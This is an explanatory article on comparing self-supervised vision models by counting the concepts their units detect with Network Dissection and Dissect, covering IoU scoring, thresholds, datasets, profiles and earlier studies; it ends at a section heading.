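# Comparing self-supervised vision models by the concepts their units detect

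## What is compared, and why accuracy is not enough

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which a second, usually much simpler program can use to name the object in the picture or draw a box around it. Researchers mostly compare vision models by how well that second program performs. They can also count how many detectors inside each model respond to objects such as cars, how many to parts such as legs, how many to materials such as fur, and how many to colours. From these counts, they can draw a map on which models with similar counts lie close together. Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022), in *Inter-model Interpretability*, drew one for self-supervised models, which learn from images without human labels.

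### Learning from images without labels

In supervised learning, people label the training images ("traffic light", "mud turtle"), and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels. Self-supervised learning instead trains the network on a task made from the images themselves, called a pretext task because nobody needs the answers. For example, the network might restore the colours of a greyscale photograph or solve a jigsaw puzzle made from a photograph. Researchers hope that the network can only do this by learning features that are useful for other tasks. A downstream task is any task they later test the pretrained network on, such as telling aircraft models apart.

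Most of the models on the map belong to two families. One is contrastive methods, which treat every training image as its own class. They make altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and train the network to give similar outputs for the copies and different outputs for other images, called negative examples. Comparing every image with every other would take too much computation, as *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) explains, so the methods differ in how they avoid this. InsDis keeps a memory bank of stored features, MoCo uses a second, slowly changing copy of the network, and SimCLR uses very large batches of images. PIRL and InfoMin are also contrastive methods.

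Clustering-based methods sort images with similar features into groups and use the groups as labels. Assigning the whole training set to groups takes the most computation, and SwAV avoids this step by making the assignments during training. SeLa and DeepCluster also clearly belong to this category. PCL (Prototypical Contrastive Learning) is usually included too, though it is also a contrastive method.

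BYOL fits neither family well. It trains a network to predict, from one altered copy of an image, the output of a slowly updated twin network for another copy, without negative examples or clusters. Ericsson and colleagues list it under contrastive methods, and repeat a suggestion that its batch normalisation, which rescales activations across the images in a batch, introduces an implicit contrast. Mustapha and colleagues also list it under contrastive methods, but when interpreting their map they group it with the methods that don't use negatives, and part of their interpretation depends on that choice.

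DINOv2 and DINOv3 are newer and now in wide use. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) lists classification, segmentation, object tracking and robotic perception among the uses of these and similar models. Both are vision transformers, an architecture that does not appear on the 2022 map. As the Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes it, a vision transformer cuts the image into fixed-size patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through layers that let them exchange information. The DINO models learn by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's own.

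### Layers, units and activation maps

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50, the architecture of every model on the map, processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit is a learned filter that the network applies at every position of the image. The unit's output, called its activation map, is therefore a grid of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write this map as a function *a*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*, *p*), the activation of unit *u* at position *p* in image *x*.

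The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, each unit produces a map of only 7 by 7 values. To see whether a unit is active on a car or on the road behind it, researchers must first stretch this map to the size of the image. The stretched map is blurry, which affects small objects most.

The best-known evidence that single units can stand for concepts comes from Bau and colleagues, who examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Five of the scene labels had to do with aviation ("hangar", "runway" and so on), but none was "airplane", and photographs of those scenes do not always contain one. One unit in the last convolutional layer nonetheless responded to airplanes. Using only a cut-off on that unit's peak activation, Bau and colleagues could separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different collection of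 photographs, with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They also found units for objects and parts in an image-generating network trained without human annotations. Such units can therefore form without labels, so it is reasonable to look for them in self-supervised models.

### Equal accuracy, different contents

The usual test of a self-supervised model is linear evaluation. Researchers freeze the network, train a simple linear classifier on its outputs with labelled images, and report the accuracy, most often on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Ericsson and colleagues collected these figures for 13 self-supervised models and then tested the models on many other datasets. SimCLR-v2 and SeLa-v2 came out almost level on ImageNet. Elsewhere they did not:

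| Test (accuracy, %) | SimCLR-v2 | SeLa-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, frozen network | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Car models, frozen network | 50.4 | 36.9 |
| Aircraft models, frozen network | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| Scenes (SUN397), frozen network | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Car models, whole network retrained | 79.8 | 85.6 |
| Aircraft models, whole network retrained | 78.7 | 82.0 |

On cars the gap is more than 13 points, even though the two models are nearly indistinguishable by ImageNet accuracy. The last two rows show that the order reversed when Ericsson and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task (fine-tuning), so an accuracy figure depends on the test procedure as well as on the model.

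Ericsson and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy correlates strongly with accuracy on other recognition tasks with many labelled examples. The correlation is weaker for tasks with few examples, for object detection and for tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, and it can disappear on unusual images. On photographs of skin lesions, with 20 examples per class, MoCo-v1 was level with the best at 53.8% while SwAV reached 47.1%, although SwAV leads MoCo-v1 on ImageNet by almost 15 points.

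A linear classifier needs only enough information to separate the classes it is given, and a network's output may hold much more. *Towards Better Understanding of Self-Supervised Representations* reports that removing up to half of the representation in models such as SimCLR, SwAV, MoCo-v2 and BYOL has little effect on linear classification. Two models could therefore differ across a large share of their units and still score the same. As an example of differing content, Ericsson and colleagues report that their self-supervised models seemed to discard colour information that the supervised network kept, presumably because their training used altered copies of each image.

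*Teaching Matters* (2023) similarly found that transformers process local and global information in a different order depending on how they were trained.

Supervised models trained on the same labels can be compared by how accurately they predict those labels and which classes they confuse. Mustapha and colleagues point out that this comparison covers only the classes in the label set, although networks also learn concepts that nobody labelled, and that it isn't available for self-supervised models. Scores on the pretext task can't replace it, because each method has its own pretext task, and Ericsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which success at the pretext task did not go with good ImageNet recognition. That leaves downstream tests, which Mustapha and colleagues consider slow and too sensitive to how well the supervised step is carried out. The reversal on cars and aircraft gives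 their view some support.

Running more tests reduces the risk of being misled by a single one, and Ericsson and colleagues ran 40. Their scores may be all that somebody choosing a model for a known job needs. We can infer from them that SimCLR-v2 has something useful for telling cars apart that SeLa-v2 lacks when frozen, but not what it is. Counting the detectors in each model might help us find out.

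The method Mustapha and colleagues chose still depends on human labels. To decide that a unit detects fur, it needs a second network that marks where the fur is, and that network learned from images people had annotated. But the method avoids training a new classifier for every task.

There is also some evidence that counting concepts would give us information that accuracy doesn't. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) measures interpretability differently, by grouping each model's features into 1,000 clusters and using a linear model to relate the clusters to human categories. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy but ranked the models differently. For SwAV and DeepCluster-v2, longer pretraining raised accuracy without changing the interpretability score.

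### The design of the 2022 study

Mustapha and colleagues study what they call inter-model interpretability, which is how a group of models relate to each other and whether they have learned similar concepts. Interpretability research usually examines one network to find out how it reaches a decision, which concepts it has learned, or which part of the image mattered.

They write that, as far as they know, they were the first to consider this. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues instead credit Network Dissection, an earlier method by Bau and others, with the first comparison of interpretability across models. Bau and others had already ranked networks by how many of their units match a concept. Both claims can be true if "inter-model" means mapping similarities between models rather than ranking them, but counting the units that match a concept was not new. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026),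 in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, still criticize the field for putting nearly all its effort into building and comparing methods, and little into how interpretable the models are.

The study uses publicly known self-supervised algorithms, each with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For comparison, it adds a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet's labels and an untrained one with random weights. Mustapha and colleagues examined only the 2,048 units in each network's last layer, which they labelled with Dissect, the 2020 version of Network Dissection. They took the downstream scores from Ericsson and colleagues.

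The paper refers to 13 self-supervised models throughout but lists 14: eight contrastive methods (InsDis, MoCo-v1 and v2, PIRL, SimCLR-v1 and v2, InfoMin, BYOL) and six clustering methods (PCL-v1 and v2, SeLa-v1 and v2, DeepCluster-v2, SwAV). The extra one is probably SeLa-v1, the only model of the 14 that Ericsson and colleagues did not test. If so, the borrowed scores include none to compare with SeLa-v1's position on the map.

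Because the architecture and the training images are fixed, a difference between two profiles cannot come from one network having more units or having trained on more images of animals. It can still come from other differences in training. Ericsson and colleagues, who downloaded ready-made models, warn that these differ in length of training, image alterations and extra architectural elements, as well as in the training objective. The v2 models, for example, mostly add longer training and more image alterations to the v1 recipe. If SwAV and MoCo-v1 have very different profiles, the cause may be clustering or the rest of the recipe, and 14 models are too few to tell which.

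The choice of layer matters too. Downstream classifiers work from the last layer's output, but a profile of that layer may miss concepts that the network detects in earlier layers. In the VGG-16 scene network that Bau and colleagues examined, the last convolutional layer had units for the most object classes, 51 compared with 28 two layers earlier. But the variety of parts was greatest at that earlier layer, which had units for 25, compared with 22 in the last. ResNet-50 is a newer architecture and may not behave the same way.

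Mustapha posted *Inter-model Interpretability* as a preprint on 24 July 2022 and revised it a week later. A note on the preprint lists it as under consideration at *Computer Vision and Image Understanding*, but this is out of date. dblp's *Array, Volume 22* (2024) lists the article, with the same title and authors, as number 100350 in the journal *Array*. The study details given here come from the preprint, and the journal version may differ.

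The whole procedure, with the checks it needs, runs as follows:

1. Label each unit with the concept whose image regions best overlap the places where the unit is most active, or leave it unlabelled if nothing overlaps well enough.
2. Count the labelled units for each concept to get the model's profile.
3. Take the same counts from baseline networks, such as one with random weights.
4. Check how far the profile changes with the labelling method and its settings.
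5. Project the profiles of all the models onto a few axes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the models differ most.
6. Work out what the axes stand for, and whether the clusters on the map are real.
7. Test whether a model's position on the map predicts its performance on downstream tasks.

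## Labelling each unit with a concept

To label a unit, researchers compare the pixels where it is most active with the pixels that people have marked as showing a concept, such as a car. If the two sets overlap enough, the unit counts as a car detector. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced this procedure in *Network Dissection*, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) described it at greater length in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They treat each unit as a crude way of outlining one concept in photographs, and score how well the outline matches the marked pixels. The procedure involves no training and passes each image through the network only once.

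*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any function that turns an input into a single number. A unit can therefore be a single filter, a weighted sum of several channels, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a model trained to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary). The same scoring should work on all of these, as long as they give a value at each position of the image.

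### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues wanted concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes, so they merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. In the slides for their *Network Dissection* talk, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, in six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source of the labels |
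|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | computed from pixel values |

These counts add up to 1,376, not 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. A door, for example, might be an object in one collection and part of a building in another. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released picks a main category for each label, which would be unnecessary if every label had only one.

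When merging the collections, Bau and colleagues gave synonyms a single label, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and left out any label with fewer than 10 images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel originally annotated "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

Most labels mark a region of the image, but scene and texture labels cover all of it. A program, rather than a human annotator, assigns the colour labels. It looks up each pixel's red, green and blue values in a table and gives the pixel the most probable of eleven colour names.

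### From activations to a mask

The first step is to run all the images through the network and record every unit's activation map. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, each map has 49 values, so Broden yields about 3.1 million activations per unit.

For each unit *u*, Network Dissection sets a threshold *T*<sub>*u*</sub> that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, so that *P*(*a*<sub>*u*</sub> > *T*<sub>*u*</sub>) = 0.005. For the ResNet-50, that is about 15,500 activations per unit, or one for every four images. Zhou and colleagues chose this strict threshold because looser ones labelled units with specific preferences as detectors of general things, such as the colour brown. The labelling function in the released code defaults to 1%, so anyone who calls it directly has to set 0.5% themselves.

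Every unit has its own threshold because some units produce much larger activations than others. But a unit's threshold is the same for all images, so a car unit can have most of its active positions in street scenes and none in kitchens.

Bau and colleagues then enlarge each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between values with weighted averages of their neighbours. On a ResNet-50 map, each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. Zhou and colleagues warn that some units respond to something off-centre, which would shift their enlarged maps by a few pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, gives slightly different results because it uses a different function to enlarge the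 maps.

The pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T*<sub>*u*</sub> form the unit's mask for that image, *M*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*).

### Scoring the overlap

Let *L*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*) be the pixels of image *x* that have the label *c*. The score of unit *u* for concept *c* is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area covered by either:

IoU<sub>*u*,*c*</sub> = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> |*M*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*) ∩ *L*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*)| / Σ<sub>*x*</sub> |*M*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*) ∪ *L*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*)|

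The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". Both sums run over all the images before the division, so the result is one score for the whole dataset, not an average of per-image scores. A large car in the foreground therefore counts for more than ten tiny ones on the horizon, because it covers more pixels.

Network Dissection computes this score for every concept and labels the unit with the highest-scoring one, provided the score exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues don't derive this threshold from anything, though they report that the ranking of networks stayed stable at other thresholds. Even the example units on their project page, which detect houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, have IoUs of only 0.058 to 0.293.

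Each unit gets only one label, even if it responds to several things. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, that is active on both horses and dogs. A unit can also be more specific than the vocabulary. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would overlap with only a small part of everything labelled "chair", and might fall below the threshold even if it detects those legs very consistently.

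### A worked example

Suppose a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels over the whole dataset and the concept "car" covers 20,000. Real counts are far larger, but the IoU depends only on their proportions. If 1,200 pixels belong to both, the union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,200 = 23,800 pixels and the IoU is 1,200 / 23,800 = 0.050, so the unit is a car detector. If only 900 pixels overlap, the union is 24,100 pixels and the IoU is 0.037, which is too low for the unit to be a car detector.

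We can also work out how much overlap is enough. If the mask has area *M*, the concept has area *C* and they share an area *I*, the condition is *I* / (*M* + *C* − *I*) > 0.04. Solving for *I* gives *I* > (*M* + *C*) / 26. In the example, *I* must exceed 25,000 / 26, or about 962 pixels.

A unit can count as a car detector even if four fifths of its mask falls on other things. That overlap is still much better than chance. Suppose there are a million pixels, of which the mask covers 0.5% and cars cover 2%. A mask placed at random would share about 100 pixels with cars, for an IoU of 0.004, a tenth of the threshold. The best of 1,197 concepts will usually have a higher IoU than one chosen at random, which is one reason to run the same measurement on an untrained network.

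### How the size of a concept limits its score

The intersection can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so the IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. In the example, the maximum is 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25, which the unit would reach if its whole mask lay on cars.

The cut-off fixes each unit's mask at roughly 0.5% of the pixels, so the highest possible score for a large concept depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. If it covers 12.5% of the pixels, the highest possible score is 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can never have a detector, even if a unit responds only to that concept. The 2020 version of the method uses a cut-off of 1%, which raises the limit to 25%.

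Concepts below the limit can still be hard to match. From the condition above, we can calculate what share of a unit's mask has to lie on the concept:

| Share of all pixels the concept covers | Mask of 0.5% | Mask of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 6% |
| 2% | 19% | 12% |
| 5% | 42% | 23% |
| 9.1% | 74% | 39% |
| 12.5% | impossible | 52% |
| 25% | impossible | impossible |

The 9.1% row matters for colours because every pixel has exactly one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers an eleventh of all pixels. With the tighter cut, a unit needs about three quarters of its mask on such a colour to get the label, while less than 40% is enough with the looser cut. The same model could easily have more colour detectors under one version of the method than under the other.

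A concept can also be too small to reach the threshold, which with a mask of 1% happens when it covers less than 0.04% of all the pixels. If it appears in one image out of a hundred, it has to fill at least 4% of each of those images on average. This is a problem for a unit that responds to one rare concept, because the cut-off fixes the size of its mask, and the rest of the mask will fall on weaker responses elsewhere.

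In Broden, these limits vary by category. The sums in the formula run only over images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Material labels, for example, come only from OpenSurfaces. Without this rule, a unit for wood would score lower for responding to wood in the other collections, where it is unlabelled. But the 0.5% is a share of the whole dataset, not of the images counted for a given category. If a category has labels in a fifth of the images and a unit is active only in those, its mask covers 2.5% of the counted pixels, and the largest concept it could detect grows from 12.5% to 62.5% of them. If the unit is mostly active in the other images, the limit falls. Colours are labelled throughout the dataset, so their limit stays at about 12.5%.

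In the images that are included, unlabelled pixels still count against the unit. According to a comment in Bau and colleagues' code, these pixels can be ignored, but doing so does not work that well.

### The 2020 version

Human annotation restricts the method to images that somebody has already annotated. For Dissect, the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues replaced the annotations with a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to the pixels of any image. The network learned to recognise objects, parts and materials from ADE20K, an annotated collection of scenes, while colour names still come from pixel values. They could then apply the method to a scene classifier, using photographs of scenes, and to an image generator, using the pictures it produced.

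Bau and colleagues write the same formula in terms of probabilities. For a random position in a random image, the IoU is the probability that the position belongs to both the mask and the concept, divided by the probability that it belongs to at least one. The IoU threshold is still 0.04, but the mask now contains the top 1% of positions. Since the segmentation network covers every category in every image, the sums now include every image, and the limit of 25% applies without adjustment.

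The vocabulary also changed. Bau and colleagues say the new one has 1,825 concepts, although the figures in their methods section (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours) add up to 1,823. It has no scenes or textures, and it has six times as many parts as Broden, mainly because each object class now has four extra parts: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object. For 335 objects, that makes 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, if the total includes all of them. A "part detector" in a Dissect profile may therefore be a unit for the top half of a car, though most readers would imagine one for a wheel.

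The segmentation network makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU against human annotation is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If it outlines a chair badly, a unit that responds to chairs correctly will get a lower score. If it labels some stools as chairs, a chair unit that also responds to those stools could get a higher score than it deserves. Concluding from a profile that a model has "more material than object detectors" would be risky, since the network segments materials much more accurately than objects. Comparisons between models are safer, because the same network labels the images for all of them.

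A unit can be useful even if its IoU is low. The airplane unit described earlier has an IoU of only 9.0%, but it separated airplanes from other objects quite well.

### Whether people accept the labels

An overlap score doesn't measure whether a person looking at the same regions would choose the same word. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which they had trained to classify scenes. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some of the phrases were Network Dissection's labels, and others were descriptions that people had written for the same units in an earlier study. The workers did not know which were which.

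The comparison covers only units that people could interpret, meaning that raters had confirmed the human description:

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

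Automatic labels did best in conv5, where raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. They did worst in conv1, because Broden's colours and textures match only a minority of the simple patterns there. This supports profiling the last layer, as the 2022 study did.

Zhou and colleagues break the results down by category. For conv5, they are:

| Category | Units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
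|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

Texture labels were by far the least convincing, and scene labels did slightly better than the human descriptions. The 2020 version has neither category. The acceptance rate for the remaining four categories is about 74%, although the figures for colours and materials are based on so few units that they could easily be 15 points off.

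Some of the rejected labels are probably near misses. Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". It gave another the texture label "chequered" where people saw windows. The second kind of disagreement distorts a profile more because it moves the unit from one category to another.

The 71% may be too low for labels that pass the 0.04 threshold. The units in the table add up to all 194 that people could interpret, so the test seems to have included labels with a lower IoU. Only 102 of the 256 units in a conv5 layer reach 0.04 on a results page from MIT CSAIL. But the test left out the 62 conv5 units that people could not interpret, so if Network Dissection labelled any of those, nobody checked whether the labels made sense. The network was also a supervised AlexNet whose units were labelled using human annotations, so the rate could be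 quite different for a self-supervised ResNet-50 labelled by Dissect.

### Whether the labelled units do anything

A label can be accurate even if the network makes little use of the unit. To test how much a network uses its units, Bau and colleagues (2020) removed units from a scene classifier by setting their output to zero. Of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, the four whose individual removal most harmed its recognition of ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. When all four were removed, the classifier's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts reduced it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scene classes barely changed. Units that were important for many classes also tended to match a concept better.

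Here Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance and looked at the labels afterwards. For a network that generates pictures of churches, they instead chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". Removing these units reduced the tree pixels in the generated pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings unchanged. This is better evidence for the labels, because the labels alone determined which units to remove.

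But almost half of the tree pixels remained. Bau and colleagues saw something similar in a network that generates kitchens, which often drew windows while a window unit was inactive. Other units presumably contribute to trees and windows without matching them well enough on their own to be labelled with them. Zhou and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations, because it scores units one at a time and misses any concept that a group of units represents jointly.

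## Counting units and concepts to make a profile

Network Dissection produces a list of 2,048 units for the last layer of a ResNet-50, some with a label and some without. Researchers compare networks by counting the labels in each list rather than comparing the lists entry by entry, because car detectors, for example, are at different positions in the list for every network.

Let *D*(*m*, *c*) be the number of units in model *m* that have the label *c*. The concept profile of *m* is the list of these numbers for all concepts. Mustapha and colleagues, who call it a Dissect profile, include only concepts that turned up in at least one of their models. That leaves 144 of the 1,825 concepts in Dissect's vocabulary. (Their breakdown into 67 objects, 54 parts, 16 materials and 8 colours adds up to 145, so one of these figures is probably off by one.)

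The unit count is the number of units with any label, Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *D*(*m*, *c*). The unique-concept count is the number of different labels, meaning the concepts for which *D*(*m*, *c*) is at least 1. The category profile adds up the concept profile within each category, which in Dissect gives four numbers, for objects, parts, materials and colours. These can be counts of either units or unique concepts, and Mustapha and colleagues show both.

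Bau and colleagues introduced the unique-concept count in 2017 under the name "unique detectors", which is easy to misread because it counts concepts, not units. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), a study of vision transformers, gives the example of ten neurons labelled "blue", which count as one concept but as ten colour neurons.

### Two invented models

Suppose Dissect finds the following labels in two small networks:

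| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "car" (object) | 1 | 9 |
| "dog" (object) | 2 | 6 |
| "sky" (object) | 0 | 1 |
| "wheel" (part) | 1 | 1 |
| "fur" (material) | 1 | 8 |
| "red" (colour) | 1 | 0 |
| Unit count | 6 | 25 |
| Unique-concept count | 5 | 5 |
| Units in the layer | 20 | 100 |
| Unit count / units in the layer | 30% | 25% |
| Unique-concept count / units in the layer | 25% | 5% |

Models A and B have the same number of unique concepts, although B has four times as many labelled units. B also has five times as many units in total, so the share of units with a label is higher in A. Dividing the number of unique concepts by the number of units in the layer gives A a score five times as high as B's.

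The category profile also depends on whether units or unique concepts are counted. Counted in units, it is (3, 1, 1, 1) for A and (16, 1, 8, 0) for B, which makes B look specialized in objects and materials. The two models look nearly the same when unique concepts are counted, with (2, 1, 1, 1) for A and (3, 1, 1, 0) for B. Even models with identical profiles could detect different concepts.

### Whether to divide by layer width

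Dividing the concept count by the number of units also changes the ranking of real networks. Zhou and colleagues compared five architectures by the number of unique concepts in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided by the number of units, VGG came first. They kept the undivided count as their main measure because it better reflects how many different concepts a network covers, but they warned that it might favour large networks.

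They also tested the effect of width directly by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers, widening its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and training it on scenes. Its accuracy was about half a point below the standard AlexNet's, but its units detected many more unique concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes.

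Layer width biases both versions of the count. The undivided count favors wide layers up to a point. Beyond that point, dividing by the number of units penalizes them. If the number of concepts stays the same while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the ratio falls by more than 60%.

Mustapha and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing layers of different widths because all their networks have 2,048 units in the last layer. Adding a vision transformer with 768 units would introduce it. Dorszewski and colleagues address it by keeping only labels that score above the average for their layer. This leaves about 310 to 330 labelled neurons per layer in each of their four transformers, so the unit counts are too similar to distinguish the models. Only the number of unique concepts and each category's share can differ much.

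### Coverage and repetition

The unique-concept count measures coverage, meaning how many concepts have at least one unit that detects them. Additional units for the same concept don't raise the count. A concept with a single unit that barely passes the IoU threshold therefore adds as much to the count as a concept with fifty excellent units.

The unit count also includes units that detect the same concept, so a few concepts can dominate it. In model B above, "car", "dog" and "fur" account for 23 of the 25 labelled units. Dividing the unit count by the unique-concept count gives the average number of units per concept, which is 1.2 for A and 5 for B.

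It is less clear what the extra units do. Mustapha and colleagues prefer the explanation that they detect different things that share a label. In their view, units that detect wheels, mirrors, smooth edges or geometric shapes can all be labelled car detectors, because most of what they respond to lies on cars. They call the repetition an artefact of Dissect, and argue that a model with many car units has not reached the level of abstraction at which one unit would be enough.

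A unit that detects wheels can get the label "car" even if the vocabulary includes "wheel", because the method fixes the size of the unit's mask and wheels may be too small to fill it. Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, of which 20,000 show cars and 500 of those show wheels. With a cut-off of 1%, the mask has 10,000 pixels. Say it covers all 500 wheel pixels, another 3,000 pixels elsewhere on cars, and 6,500 pixels of other things. The IoU with "wheel" is 500 / 10,000 = 0.05. The IoU with "car" is 3,500 / (10,000 + 20,000 − 3,500) = 0.13, which is higher, so the unit is labelled "car".

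The other possibility is redundancy, where several units respond to much the same thing. *Towards Better Understanding of Self-Supervised Representations* reports that up to half of a self-supervised representation can be removed with little loss in linear classification, which would fit this explanation. But the result doesn't settle the matter, because units for different concepts might be just as dispensable. If the classifier already has a unit for wheels, removing those for mirrors and smooth edges might make little difference.

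Zhou and colleagues give some evidence that units for the same object detect distinct patterns. They compared the two best detectors for the same object in several networks and found that what the units responded to varied in appearance, even within one network. Mustapha and colleagues' main evidence is that the numbers of car and food units change along the axes of their map, but this would also happen if the extra units were copies of each other. Comparing the masks of all the car units in a model would test directly whether the units are redundant. The masks should cover mostly the same pixels if they are, and different pixels of the same cars if the units detect different parts.

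Both explanations could be true of the same model, but they lead to different readings of its profile. If model B's nine car units detect nine different parts of cars, B may be better than A at telling types of car apart, but if they are copies, B uses nine units to do what A does with one.

### The early methods, 2017 and 2018

Bau and colleagues applied these counts to ten self-supervised networks in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues extended the set to twelve. One network was based on VGG, and the rest used AlexNet or a close variant. The pretext tasks predated contrastive learning in its present form. They included solving jigsaw puzzles, colourising images, putting video frames in order, filling in missing parts of an image and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame.

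The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Supervised training on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, produced the most unique concepts. On their project page, Bau and colleagues concluded that no self-supervised task came close to supervised training in interpretability. The supervised networks also used AlexNet, so the architecture can't explain the gap.

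The pretext task seemed to influence which detectors formed. Some object and part detectors appeared in the sound network, where recognising people and cars would help to predict noises, and in the jigsaw network, which has to fit the parts of objects together. The colourisation network had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that units represent what the pretext task requires, but predicting colours surely requires some representation of colour. A simpler explanation is that the network trained on greyscale images, so its units had no colour to respond to.

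Other parts of the training can also shift the balance between textures and objects. When Zhou and colleagues trained a supervised AlexNet without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the version trained with dropout. So a profile with many textures doesn't necessarily mean the network was self-supervised. The random starting weights seem to matter less, since three further networks that started from different weights had similar unit counts and unique-concept counts.

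### Contrastive models, 2021

By 2021, contrastive methods had replaced most of the older pretext tasks. Yejin You's MIT master's thesis, *Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability* (2021), compared a contrastive network with an equivalent supervised one. David Bau and Antonio Torralba, two of the creators of Network Dissection, supervised the thesis. The contrastive network's units tended to match parts of objects, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while the supervised network's units tended to match the whole dog or person.

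These examples look like the box halves in Dissect's vocabulary, so a "part" may only mean that a unit is active on less than the whole animal. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a network's output, also suggested that the contrastive network relied more on specific parts of the image. The contrastive features transferred better to fine-grained classification, where small details often matter.

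You's finding makes category profiles harder to interpret. A unit for the top half of a dog counts as a part detector, while a unit for the whole dog counts as an object detector. A contrastive model could therefore have few object detectors but many units for dogs.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, varied the amount of supervision within a single method. MoCo matches an image only with altered copies of itself, while UniMoCo also matches a labelled image with others that have the same label. They trained ResNet-50 models with 0% (equivalent to MoCo-v2), 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of ImageNet's labels, and included a sixth network with ordinary supervised training. They then labelled the units of all six with Network Dissection, which took up to an hour and a half per model on one graphics card.

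The unit count rose steadily with the share of labels, and even with no labels it was higher than in the ordinary supervised network. The unique-concept count was highest with 10% of the labels and showed no clear trend. Dai and colleagues suspect that this count misses some concepts because each unit gets only one concept label.

They propose the unit count as a measure of how well a model will transfer, because it agreed better than ImageNet accuracy with their results on object detection. On COCO, a standard detection dataset, MoCo-v2 scored 39.0 and the supervised network 38.2, although the supervised network led by 76.5% to 71.1% on ImageNet. The agreement isn't perfect, since the COCO score peaked at 39.8 with 60% of the labels and then fell slightly to 39.6, while the unit count kept rising. Six models are also a weak basis for a general rule. But the study isolates the effect of labels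 on a profile better than a comparison of ready-made models, because the five UniMoCo models differ only in how many labels they had.

### The 2022 comparison

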